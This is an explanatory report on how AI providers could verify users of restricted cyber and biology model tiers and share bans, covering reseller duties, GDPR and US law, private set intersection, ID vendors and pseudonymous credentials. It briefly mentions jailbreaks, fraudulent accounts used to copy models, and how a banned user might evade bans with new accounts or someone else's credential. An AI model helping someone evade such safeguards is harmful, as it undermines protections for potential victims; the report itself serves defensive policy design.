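WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply when a data center's direct customer is a permitted company that trains or provides AI models for a restricted one. A developer that served a large Chinese company from a data center in Malaysia could therefore bring that data center under the rule. But the rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, and Mara's firm would use far fewer than 758 chips.

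WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this, because Congress hasn't passed a bill that would have extended export controls to cloud access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centers' existing contracts may not give them the information they need about their customers' customers.

AI developers could include the presumption in their own contracts. If a reseller refused to describe its customer checks, the developer would assume it had none and refuse to supply it.

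### Three ways to divide the duty

Someone has to be responsible for checking Mara when she subscribes to Northgate's tool. Suppose she uses her own name and her firm's real registration number, and Northgate doesn't know about the ban.

The developer could verify everyone who uses its model, including people who use it inside other companies' products. Northgate would send Mara to Anthropic's portal, and Anthropic would recognize her and refuse. Of the three arrangements, only this one stops her on the first day without companies exchanging ban records.

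It would be a heavy burden on everyone else. If 1,000 companies like Northgate each had 5,000 subscribers, Anthropic would have to check up to five million people, most of whom want nothing dangerous. Subscribers to a product that switched among models from four developers would each have to go through four checks. Northgate would also have to reveal its customers to a supplier that might one day compete with it.

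Second, the intermediary could verify its customers under its contract with the developer, much as BIS proposed for cloud resellers in 2024. Mara would show her passport once, to Northgate, however many models the tool used. Northgate would accept her, because the passport is genuine and her ban is recorded in Anthropic's files, not Northgate's. Northgate could ask about earlier bans on its sign-up form, but that would help only if she answered truthfully.

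Northgate also earns money from every subscriber it accepts, so it has a reason to do the checks badly. Anthropic could demand audits and cut off resellers that fail them, but it would have to audit 1,000 companies. The contract would also need to say who monitors customers after sign-up, since Northgate could check every passport without reviewing any usage logs.

The third possibility is to give the duty to whichever company can see both who the customer is and what they do. That is the developer in a direct sale, the firm whose staff operate the model in a managed service, and Northgate in Mara's case. Northgate would still give her access, but it could notice that a two-person firm was examining a clinic's network, ask whether she had the clinic's permission, and close her account if she did not. Anthropic would have seen only a suspicious request among requests from 5,000 people.

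A company could try to escape this duty by keeping no logs or asking for no names, so the duty would have to fall on any company that could reasonably have seen both the usage logs and the customer's name. BIS's 2024 proposal used a similar idea when it defined knowledge to include willful avoidance of facts. Where no company can see both, as when a platform stores nothing and the seller knows only an email address, the developer could withhold the model's riskier capabilities.

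Verification by the developer looks like the best choice for the restricted cyber and biology tiers. These tiers have far fewer customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI already insist on approving cyber customers who come through a cloud platform. If Mara's firm applied again from a new Amazon account, Anthropic could match the firm's registration number to the ban.

For general models inside other companies' products, the third arrangement seems better because it puts the duty on the company that can act against one user without cutting off the rest. The normal safeguards would limit what Mara could do with Northgate's tool in the meantime, but Northgate would have to learn about the ban from Anthropic to refuse her on the first day.

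## May providers share information about their customers?

How much Anthropic may tell Northgate or OpenAI about Mara's ban depends on the kind of information and where she lives. Anthropic can describe her method almost freely, but it takes a much bigger legal risk if it names her and accuses her of a crime.

### What AI companies share now

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

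- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to get unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

The Forum gives "potential threat actors" as an example of the threat information members may share. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that recipients may use the information to profile such actors. So members could probably warn each other about a named hacking group, but the Forum's public descriptions don't mention customer identities, verification results or bans.

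Mara also doesn't fit the definition of a threat well. She had approved access to the model when she used it to attack a clinic, so she didn't break into it and may not have manipulated it. The companies that copied Claude through fraudulent accounts fit better, because their access was unauthorized. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that OpenAI has confirmed it shares information through the Forum to detect such copying. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

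The Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much members share or how often the sharing stops anyone. xAI and Mistral are not members, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

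The Forum deliberately keeps the agreement narrow. It argues that information without context burdens its recipients, and a bare list of everyone a provider has banned would have this problem. The Forum's members may also be unsure how much the law lets them share. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows.

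### A ban list under European law

If AI providers shared a list of people they had banned for serious misuse, and the list included customers in the EU, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply. This would be true even if every provider were American, because they offer services to people in the EU. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. A company's name and registration number usually aren't personal data, but the record of a two-person firm may be, because it can identify the owner.

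The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data only on a controller's instructions. Providers that designed the list together would probably be joint controllers, and Mara could send a request to any of them. A firm they hired to store the list would be a processor, unless it decided which bans were serious enough to include. If Persona acts as a processor for OpenAI and Anthropic, it can't match their customers on its own initiative.

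Controllers also need one of six legal grounds. Consent would be unreliable, since Mara could withdraw it as soon as a provider banned her. A provider can serve her without telling its competitors about her, so it can't rely on its contract with her. Nor does any general EU law oblige AI providers to share their bans. The most plausible ground is therefore legitimate interests, which requires the providers to show that:

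- they are pursuing a lawful interest, such as preventing attacks
- they need to share the data to achieve it
- Mara's interests and rights don't outweigh it

Mara's entry might pass this balancing test. A reviewer has seen the evidence, an attack on a clinic can do serious harm, and Mara has had a chance to appeal. The case for listing is much weaker for a 17-year-old whom Anthropic banned because of his age, or a traveler who opened an account in an unsupported country. Listing them would do little for safety and could shut them out of six services instead of one. A lawful list would probably have to leave out most bans.

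The providers also have to respect purpose limitation, which means using data only in ways compatible with the purpose they collected it for. Mara gave her passport to get access, and warning another company is a different purpose. Before collecting verification data for a shared list, Anthropic would have to change what it tells users about who receives that data. Using passports it already holds would be harder to justify.

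### Faces and accusations

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not an exception. The providers would probably need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent has to be a free choice, which is doubtful if customers can't get access without agreeing. The providers would therefore have the most difficulty justifying the sharing of face templates, even though it is one of their most effective ways to catch Mara when she returns with a false passport.

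Under Article 10, a private company may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or when EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards. "Banned for attacking a hospital network" accuses Mara of a crime, though no court has convicted her. It is less clear whether Article 10 covers a company's own suspicion before the police become involved. Writing "category 2 violation" instead would protect her very little if every member knew that category 2 meant hacking.

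### When a provider relies on another's decision

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but wouldn't reveal how it had weighed her data, citing trade secrecy. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

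Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court held that SCHUFA's score was itself such a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

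The same gap could arise if a classifier at provider A banned Mara and added her to the list, and provider B's software then rejected everyone on it. A might still have duties to her even if it called the entry only advice. But SCHUFA predicted future behavior, while a ban records past conduct, and if a person at A decided on the ban, the listing would no longer be solely automated. Losing access would also have to affect the customer significantly. Jonas, who earns his living from bug bounties, could show this more easily than someone who wanted help with a hobby.

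The GDPR allows automated decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can ask for human review, give her side and contest the result. B could avoid most of these difficulties by having an employee review Mara's application when it produces a match. The reviewer would need real freedom to accept her and some evidence to judge by. A list containing only names would leave the reviewer little choice but to copy A's decision.

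### Notice, correction and transfers abroad

When A collects Mara's data, it has to tell her who may receive it. B normally has to tell her that it has information about her and where the information came from. She can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected and object to being listed. If A reverses the ban after an appeal, it generally has to tell the other providers. A controller can sometimes withhold a notice that would seriously undermine its purpose in using the data, such as by warning a suspect, but Mara already knows that A banned her.

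Entries also have to expire. A companion case on SCHUFA concerned records of people's release from their remaining debts. The public insolvency register kept these records for six months, but the credit agencies' own code of conduct allowed three years. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), private agencies could not keep them longer than the public register did. No public register of AI bans exists, so the ruling doesn't set a fixed period for keeping entries about them. Still, AI providers probably couldn't justify keeping an entry for years just because their own code allowed it.

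The providers need a further legal basis to send the list outside the EU. US companies certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework may receive data from the EU, and others usually sign standard contractual clauses. A Chinese member would be harder to include because the EU hasn't recognized China's data protection as adequate, and the providers would have to consider whether the Chinese authorities could demand the list.

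### Why a hashed passport number can still identify someone

The providers might try to avoid these duties by pseudonymizing the data, which means replacing names with codes. The Court of Justice ruled on pseudonymized data in 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It then pseudonymized some of the comments and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte.

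The court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), explains that such data isn't personal data for everyone in every case. If Deloitte couldn't identify who wrote the comments, they might not be personal data in its hands. But the Board could identify the writers, so its duty to inform them applied before it transferred anything. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation defines personal data the same way as the GDPR.

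A ban list works only if the providers sharing it can recognize the people on it. When Mara applies to B, B can use her passport to calculate the same code that A put on the list. In an earlier ruling on vehicle identification numbers, which Keller and Heckman (2025) quote, the court asked whether the businesses receiving a number could reasonably link it to a person. B can plainly link the code to Mara.

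The code would usually be a hash. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, and the same passport number always produces the same hash. Nobody can practically recover the input from a good hash function's output alone, but anyone can hash every possible passport number and compare the results with the list. A nine-digit number has only one billion possible values. A computer that calculates ten million hashes per second would finish in 100 seconds, and its owner could then read every passport number on the list.

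Replacing the first digit with a letter helps little, because the same computer can try all 26 × 10⁸ possibilities in 260 seconds. The providers could choose a deliberately slow hash that takes a tenth of a second. Trying a billion numbers would then take about three years on one processor, but only 28 hours on a thousand. They could also mix a secret key into each hash. This stops outsiders, but every provider that calculates the hashes itself needs the key, and a dishonest employee or a thief who gets it can still try every number.

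### Comparing lists without revealing them

With private set intersection, two companies can find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. One common method works as follows:

1. A and B use the same public procedure to turn each passport number into a mathematical value. Each company also chooses a secret number, which we can call a for A and b for B.
2. A raises the value of each banned customer to the power a, divides by a large prime number, and keeps only the remainder. It sends these remainders to B.
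3. B does the same with its applicants, using b, and sends its remainders to A.
4. A applies a to B's remainders and returns them in the same order. B applies b to A's.
5. B compares the two results. The order of the secrets makes no difference, because (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ, so a passport on both lists produces the same final number.

Suppose the prime is 23, Mara's value is 4, A's secret is 3 and B's is 5. A calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, and B then calculates 18⁵, which leaves 3. If B goes first, 4⁵ leaves 12, and A then calculates 12³, which also leaves 3. Jonas's value is 9 and ends up as 6, so he doesn't match. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to work out the secrets.

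B learns that Mara is on A's list and how long the list is, but not who else is on it. A learns only how many applicants B submitted. B can't test a billion passport numbers by itself, because it doesn't have A's secret. But it could submit a billion invented applicants for A to process, so A has to limit the number of queries.

This method finds only exact matches, so it may miss Mara if her passport number changes when she renews. It also doesn't distinguish mistaken bans from justified ones. The GDPR still applies because the comparison is meant to tell B something about her. But A never sees the names of B's innocent applicants, which should help the providers pass the balancing test. A credential that customers carry from one provider to another could avoid the comparison, but Mara would have no reason to present one that recorded her ban.

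### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and amended its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act recognizes certain interests as legitimate in advance, including detecting, investigating and preventing crime. A provider that needs to share Mara's details to prevent a crime can use this ground without weighing her interests against its own. In many cases, the act also treats crime prevention as compatible with a company's original purpose for collecting the data.

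Providers still have to show that sharing is necessary, and they need a separate legal condition for biometric or criminal-offence data. A provider that relies on the new ground can't let software alone make a decision that significantly affects someone. British law makes it easier to tell B about Mara, but a person at B still has to consider her application.

### The United States

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but several narrower laws could apply. One is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers organizations that regularly collect information about consumers and supply it to others who decide whether to give someone credit, insurance or a job. It can also cover reports used for other transactions the consumer started. ChexSystems, which tells banks about people's past problems with bank accounts, operates under this act.

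An AI ban list run by a central body could resemble ChexSystems. The body would have to take reasonable steps to keep the list accurate, let people see and dispute their entries, and generally remove negative information after seven years. A provider that refused someone because of the list would have to tell them so and name the body that runs it. These duties would give Mara much of the protection she has in Hamburg.

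A company's report on its own dealings with a customer doesn't count as a consumer report. OpenAI could therefore tell Anthropic directly what Mara did on its platform without becoming a credit bureau. The act protects individuals, so it probably wouldn't cover a list of companies either.

Providers that collect or share face templates risk lawsuits in Illinois. Under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company must inform people in writing and get a written release before it collects scans of their face geometry. It also needs their consent to share the scans, with a few exceptions such as a warrant. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If providers unlawfully shared the templates of 10,000 people from Illinois, the damages could reach $10 million even at the lower rate.

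The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, by contrast, encourages companies to share information about cyber threats and defenses with each other or the government by giving them legal protection. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists protection from antitrust liability and from liability for disclosing personal information related to a threat. The act also overrides conflicting state law, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

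These protections probably cover the exploit Mara used and the network addresses from which she attacked the clinic. They are less likely to cover her passport number, because companies have to remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. Breaching consumer terms of service doesn't by itself count as a threat under the act, so the act wouldn't cover many bans. It also gives providers little protection for sharing information about a customer they banned for dangerous biology.

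Providers can't rely on the act for long either. It first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since revived or extended it for a few months at a time, most recently until December 11, 2026. The House passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun floor debate on its version as of November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported.

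In early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap budget that would last into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). It is unclear whether that budget would also extend the act. If the act lapsed, companies would lose its protection from lawsuits, though sharing would not automatically become illegal. Industry groups say a lapse would also endanger Gold Eagle, a US Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and government agencies find and fix software flaws.

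### What would be easiest to share?

These rules suggest the following order, from easiest to hardest:

| Information | In Mara's case | Main legal difficulty | What another provider could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack patterns | The sequence of requests she used to prepare the attack | Little, if the description identifies nobody | Train its classifiers to notice the same method |
| Technical indicators | Network addresses, malicious files | A network address may be personal data | Watch for the same traffic, until she changes it |
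| Organization names | Her firm's name and registration number | A small firm's record may identify its owner, and a false entry can ruin its business | Review any application from the firm |
| Personal identities | Her name and passport number | The GDPR's balancing test, perhaps US credit-reporting law | Recognize her when she shows her passport |
| Reasons for a ban | A named accusation, with logs of the attack | Limits on criminal-offence data, the clinic's confidential information, possible defamation | Judge whether the ban was justified |

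The Forum's agreement already covers much of the first two rows. Attack patterns may also be the most useful information against people who hide their identity, because a classifier can recognize the method whatever name the customer uses.

Sharing the names of banned organizations looks like the best next step. Both companies' offensive cyber tiers are mainly for organizations, so a list of banned firms could cover most customers in those tiers without a shared register of passports. Mara could start another company, but Anthropic's rule that small testing firms must be at least a year old would slow her down. Anthropic could also give the list to Northgate, which would then have a reason to examine her subscription.

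Providers should probably share personal identities only after a reviewer has confirmed serious misuse. Using private set intersection to find shared customers would keep everyone else's details out of the exchange. B could then ask A for its reasons in Mara's case and hear her answer before deciding. To warn the whole industry about what she did, A can publish it as an attack pattern without her name or the clinic's.

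## Could one verification be reused at several providers?

When Jonas applies to both OpenAI and Anthropic, he has to photograph the same passport twice for the same outside firm, because both companies use Persona. He could avoid this if Persona passed his result from one company to the other, or if he carried a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement about him that he can present to many services. Either would save an honest tester some work, but Anthropic still wouldn't necessarily learn that OpenAI had banned Mara.

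### When providers use the same vendor

Persona holds Jonas's ID and selfie, but Anthropic, as the controller of its users' verification data, decides how Persona may use them and when to delete them. Anthropic's staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but the company doesn't copy the images to its own systems. Persona may use the data only to provide and support verification and to improve its fraud prevention. The fraud prevention use might let Persona learn from a forged passport at one company and catch similar forgeries at another, but Anthropic doesn't explain how much it allows.

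Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, wrote in February 2026 that customers choose which checks to run, how long to keep the data (up to a maximum that Persona sets), and whom to accept. The security researcher vmfunc, who published Song's emails, noted in *the watchers, pt. 2* (2026) that outsiders can't verify much of what Song wrote. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules do differ. OpenAI lists residence permits among the IDs it accepts and Anthropic doesn't, so a tester whose only photo ID is a residence permit might pass at OpenAI and fail at Anthropic, even though Persona runs both checks.

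Persona has a tool, Connect, for passing a verification from one customer to another. Persona (2025) developed it with financial technology and cryptocurrency companies such as Coinflow and BitGo, and it is still in beta. Following the procedure in Persona's *Connect Overview*, Jonas's verification could move from OpenAI to Anthropic like this:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic set up a connection between their Persona accounts.
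2. Jonas agrees to share his data. OpenAI creates a token for his verification and sends it to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic redeems the token, which fills in the parts of its own check that the data cover.
4. If Anthropic needs something that OpenAI never collected, Jonas supplies only that.

Anthropic could run its own checks on the shared data and might catch a forgery that OpenAI missed. Persona is also giving selected partners the option to copy the first company's results without repeating the checks. If Anthropic did this, it would accept the forgery too.

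Neither company mentions Connect in its published verification rules. To use it, Anthropic would first have to change its promise to keep verification data between the user, Persona and itself. Connect also requires the customer's consent, and Mara would be unlikely to agree to a transfer that revealed her ban.

Reusing an ID check would also save little time, since Anthropic says its check usually takes under five minutes. Anthropic aims to decide a Red Team application in two weeks, so reusing business verification or evidence of past testing work would save applicants more. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* suggests that employers might use AI companies' ID checks to verify their own staff. A mistake by Persona could then affect someone's job as well as their access to Claude.

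### What a breach or a common error would do

On February 16, 2026, vmfunc and two other researchers reported that they had found readable source code on one of Persona's servers. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the nearly 2,500 files showed 269 kinds of check, including searches for bad press and comparisons of faces with watchlists. Song replied that these checks were optional and that no customer necessarily needed all of them.

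In *Post-incident review*, Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), explained that an engineer had left source maps on a test server. Source maps turn the compressed code that every visitor's browser downloads back into readable code. According to Harris, the maps exposed no customer data or passwords, and Persona took the server offline 24 minutes after its security team heard about the report. Persona has since banned public source maps on all its servers.

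By Persona's account, no passports leaked, but readable code can still help a forger. Persona makes its browser code hard to read partly to hide how it detects fraud, although Harris says the company doesn't rely on this as a main defense. A trick that beat Persona's check might work at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The researchers also asked about a Persona server called openai-watchlistdb, which had been running since November 2023. Song said it compares a person's name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists and stores nothing. He also wrote that over 99% of matches with watchlists and lists of political figures are false, and that the same person often gets false matches at many organizations. If OpenAI refused someone because of a false match and Anthropic copied the result, that person would lose access to both.

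Photos of government IDs did leak in an earlier incident at the chat platform Discord. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), an intruder seeking a ransom may have seen the IDs of about 70,000 users. Discord used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. It blamed 5CA, a customer service contractor. SecurityWeek reported that 5CA denied it had been hacked or had handled IDs for Discord, and that the company said human error may have caused the incident.

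Neither company blamed Persona, but the case shows why appeals need as much protection as the original check. A vendor may delete most documents within minutes while support staff keep copies elsewhere to handle complaints. Anthropic avoids making such copies by having its staff view the records on Persona's platform, but a thief who took over a staff account might still be able to see the records.

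Sharing a vendor also increases how much a single breach can expose. Suppose provider A has verified 200,000 people and provider B another 100,000, and each vendor has a 1% chance of losing all its records in a given year. On average, 3,000 people a year lose their data, whether or not A and B share a vendor. But the chance of losing all 300,000 records in the same year is 0.01% with two independent vendors and 1% with one. A large vendor may be able to afford better security, but it is a more attractive target.

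Wrongful rejections work in a similar way. If two providers use products that each reject 10% of honest applicants, and the products' errors are unrelated, only 1% of honest applicants are rejected by both. If both providers use the same product and it always rejects the same people, the figure is 10%.

### How one credential would work at two providers

With a credential, Jonas would keep the signed record himself. Suppose he lives in Romania, which plans to launch its version of the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for official credentials, on January 14, 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't accept a credential from the wallet under their current rules, because Anthropic refuses digital and mobile IDs, and OpenAI refuses digital ID cards and mobile driver's licenses. If both companies changed those rules, Jonas could use the same credential at each.

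The process starts when a person enrolls for a credential. Biometric Update's *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet* reports that people with an electronic identity card will be able to enroll remotely, using the card's chip and PIN. People with the older card will have to wait until the second quarter and enroll in person. Romania's interior ministry then issues the credential, which contains details such as Jonas's name and birth date, and signs it with a private key, a number that only the ministry has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

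Jonas's phone creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected hardware. The ministry includes the phone's public key in the credential it signs. A thief who copied the credential to another phone couldn't use it without the private key.

Selective disclosure lets Jonas reveal some details and hide others. In a common design, the ministry adds a random number to each detail, hashes the two together, and signs the list of hashes. To prove his nationality, Jonas reveals that detail and its random number. The provider hashes the two together and checks that the result is on the signed list. The random numbers stop the provider from finding his birth date by hashing every possible date, the way someone could recover a hashed passport number. The ministry can also sign the statement "over 18", so Jonas can prove he is old enough for Daybreak Blue without revealing his birth date.

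To check Jonas's credential, OpenAI sends his phone a new random number and asks for his name and proof of age. He approves the request, and the phone signs the number with its private key. Someone who recorded the exchange couldn't reuse it, because the next request would contain a different number. A week later, Jonas presents the same credential to Anthropic. Each provider checks the ministry's signature without contacting the other provider or Persona.

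Revocation cancels a credential before it expires. If Jonas loses his phone, the ministry can revoke his credential, number 48,213, by changing the digit in that position on a published list from 0 to 1. Providers can download the whole list, so the ministry doesn't learn whose credential they are checking. But a provider that checks the list only when Jonas signs up won't notice a later revocation.

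A credential signed by the ministry would avoid one of the biggest weaknesses of today's checks, which is that fake documents are hard to spot through a phone camera. A forger would have to steal the ministry's key or fool the ministry. The companies have good reason to refuse a screenshot of a digital ID, since anyone can edit one, but less reason to refuse a credential whose signature they can check.

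### Which credentials could providers accept?

Every EU country must offer at least one digital identity wallet by December 24, 2026, as Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains, but most will probably be late. In October, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported that Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch on time. Six countries had a test version, 17 were still working on theirs, and Bulgaria admitted it would miss the deadline. By December 2, a Latvian official thought almost no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Romania wants to meet it with a limited test release on December 22.

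National wallets have to be certified as well as launched. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reported that the European Commission's register didn't yet list any as certified, and quoted an expert who thought certification could take until late 2027. Companies that want to accept wallets also have to register in a member state, so an American AI provider would need a European subsidiary.

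Public services must accept EU digital identity wallets from the end of 2026, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority (RIA). Some private companies must do so by December 24, 2027, including those in fields such as banking, energy, health and telecommunications that must use strong authentication by law or contract, though small companies are exempt. Very large online platforms must also accept a wallet when a user asks to log in with one. It is unclear whether any AI provider falls into either group.

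A provider could accept wallets voluntarily, but it would still need another way to verify people, because using a wallet is optional. Kennedys' *The European Digital Identity Framework* notes that people who decline to use one must not lose access to services as a result.

The closest US equivalent is the mobile driving licence, which some states issue. It also uses signed hashes so that the holder can reveal only some details. The international standard for these licences first covered presenting them in person, and a later specification added presenting them to websites. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped refusing mobile licences, testers whose state offers one could use it instead of a photo of the plastic card.

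Companies can have credentials too. The EU wallet is open to businesses, and the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) works internationally. The vLEI is a digital version of the LEI, a 20-character code that identifies a company, mainly in financial transactions. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the codes, authorizes certain firms to sign these credentials for companies. A company can then sign credentials for people who act on its behalf.

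This would suit the hospital with its own red team. The team's leader could show OpenAI and Anthropic that the hospital exists and has authorized her. If she left, the hospital could revoke her credential, and both providers would find out the next time they checked it. A business verification done once at sign-up doesn't alert them to a later change like this.

LEI records usually also list a company's parent, which could help Anthropic discover that a Beijing firm owns the software company in Singapore. But companies supply much of this information themselves and can sometimes decline to name a parent.

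Credentials for professional qualifications could save the most time. EU wallets can hold professional certificates, so a testing organization could sign a statement that Jonas had passed its exam. A reviewer could then check the signature instead of searching for his name on a website. But a signature can't prove good intent, and Mara's credentials would all be genuine.

### Why a private credential can hide a ban

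Jonas may not want OpenAI and Anthropic to know that he uses both. Even if his name is hidden, showing both companies the same credential gives them the same signature, hashes and public key, which they could compare to link his accounts. They could also link them by his position on the revocation list.

The ministry could solve this by issuing Jonas, say, 20 single-use credentials with different keys, hashes and list positions. The two companies could then match the credentials only with the ministry's help. A stronger method is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets Jonas prove he has a valid credential without showing it.

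The same privacy would help Mara. If she proved only that she was an adult with a testing certificate, provider B would have nothing to compare with A's ban list. To stop her, B would need some way to recognize her, which an unlinkable credential prevents.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that solves part of this problem. It proves that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder appears at each service under a different pseudonym. Services can't link these pseudonyms, even if they cooperate with one another and with the issuer.

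One way to create such pseudonyms uses the same arithmetic as private set intersection. Mara's credential contains a secret number that only her phone holds, and each provider has a public number. Her phone combines the two to produce the pseudonym, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that she used the secret from a valid credential.

Suppose the prime is 23, A's number is 4, B's is 9, and Mara's secret is 5. Her pseudonym at A is the remainder when 4⁵ = 1,024 is divided by 23, which is 12. At B, it is the remainder when 9⁵ = 59,049 is divided by 23, which is 8. With the much larger numbers of a real system, nobody could tell that the two pseudonyms belong to the same person.

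If Provider A bans Mara and she comes back with a new email address, her phone produces the pseudonym 12 again, and A recognizes her without seeing her passport. A could also use the pseudonyms to allow one account per person or limit how much each person can do.

At B, however, Mara's pseudonym is 8, so B won't find her on A's ban list even if A sends the whole list. A also can't get the issuer to cancel her credential, because the issuer can't tell whom pseudonym 12 belongs to. If Mara attacks a clinic, A can't give the police her name unless it learned her name some other way.

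Mara could also get around A's ban with another person's credential. Adler and colleagues see advantages in having several issuers because people can choose one they trust, but having several might also let Mara get a second credential under a different secret. And if she pays both providers with the same card, the card could link her pseudonyms.

A and B could make bans carry over by agreeing to use the same public number for their restricted tiers. Mara would then appear as 12 at both companies, and they could share a ban list without names or passport numbers, though data-protection law would probably still apply. But they could also see that Jonas used both tiers. His activity at all other services would remain separate.

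Alternatively, A and B could keep their own numbers and ask each applicant to prove that they are not on the other's list. Jonas's secret is 6, and 4⁶ leaves a remainder of 2, so his result at A would be 2. He can prove to B that his result would not be 12, the entry on A's list, without revealing his secret or the result. Mara can't prove this because her result at A is 12. Applicants need a separate proof for every entry, so the work grows with the list. Every applicant also needs a credential that supports these proofs.

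| What the provider receives | Can it recognize Mara if she returns? | Can another provider enforce the ban? | What could providers learn by comparing records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport details | Yes, if it keeps them and she uses the same identity | Yes, if they share the ban | Who she is and which providers she uses |
| A different pseudonym for each provider | Yes, if she uses the same credential | No | Nothing from the pseudonyms |
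| One pseudonym for all restricted tiers | Yes, if she uses the same credential | Yes, if they share the ban | Which tiers the same unnamed person uses |
| Different pseudonyms and proof that she isn't on a ban list | Yes, if she uses the same credential | Yes, if they share the list | Whether an applicant can show that they aren't banned |

Both changes would also spread mistaken bans. B would know that A had banned someone, but not necessarily why, and an innocent person might have to give up her anonymity to appeal.

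Pseudonyms don't fit the restricted tiers very well. Anthropic's reviewers want to see a company's registration and its credits for finding flaws, which they can't check without knowing who the applicant is. A credential that includes the applicant's name would be more useful for these tiers, and it would also let providers check whether the applicant has been banned.

Provider-specific pseudonyms seem a better choice for general accounts. A provider that mainly wants to stop people from opening dozens of accounts doesn't need to know their names. It could let Mara use a pseudonym for ordinary work and ask who she is when she applies for help with exploits.

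## What would a common standard have to specify?

A signed credential could prove Jonas's identity to both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies would still have to agree on what he may do and what happens if one of them removes him. They have little to build on. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) found no shared international standard for how developers give access to outside experts who test their models, and described access decisions as ad hoc.

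Existing programs usually explain how to get access better than what happens afterwards. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programs that give academics access to frontier AI. Nine stated who was eligible, but six didn't state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or results. The sample is small, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber programs have a similar gap. Neither program's main page gives an expiry date for approvals.

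### Who needs a check, and how strict should it be?

A standard would have to define the capabilities that trigger a check. A list of tasks, such as writing a working exploit, would be more useful than a list of model names, which would soon be out of date. The standard would also need an agreed test of whether a model can do each task, since a model that can't write exploits doesn't need a check for them.

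Providers can apply such a list to individual requests. In one design from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, everyone can use the general model, and software checks a user's permission only when a request involves a dual-use capability. The software would check Mara's permission if she asked for an exploit, but not if she used the model to review her code.

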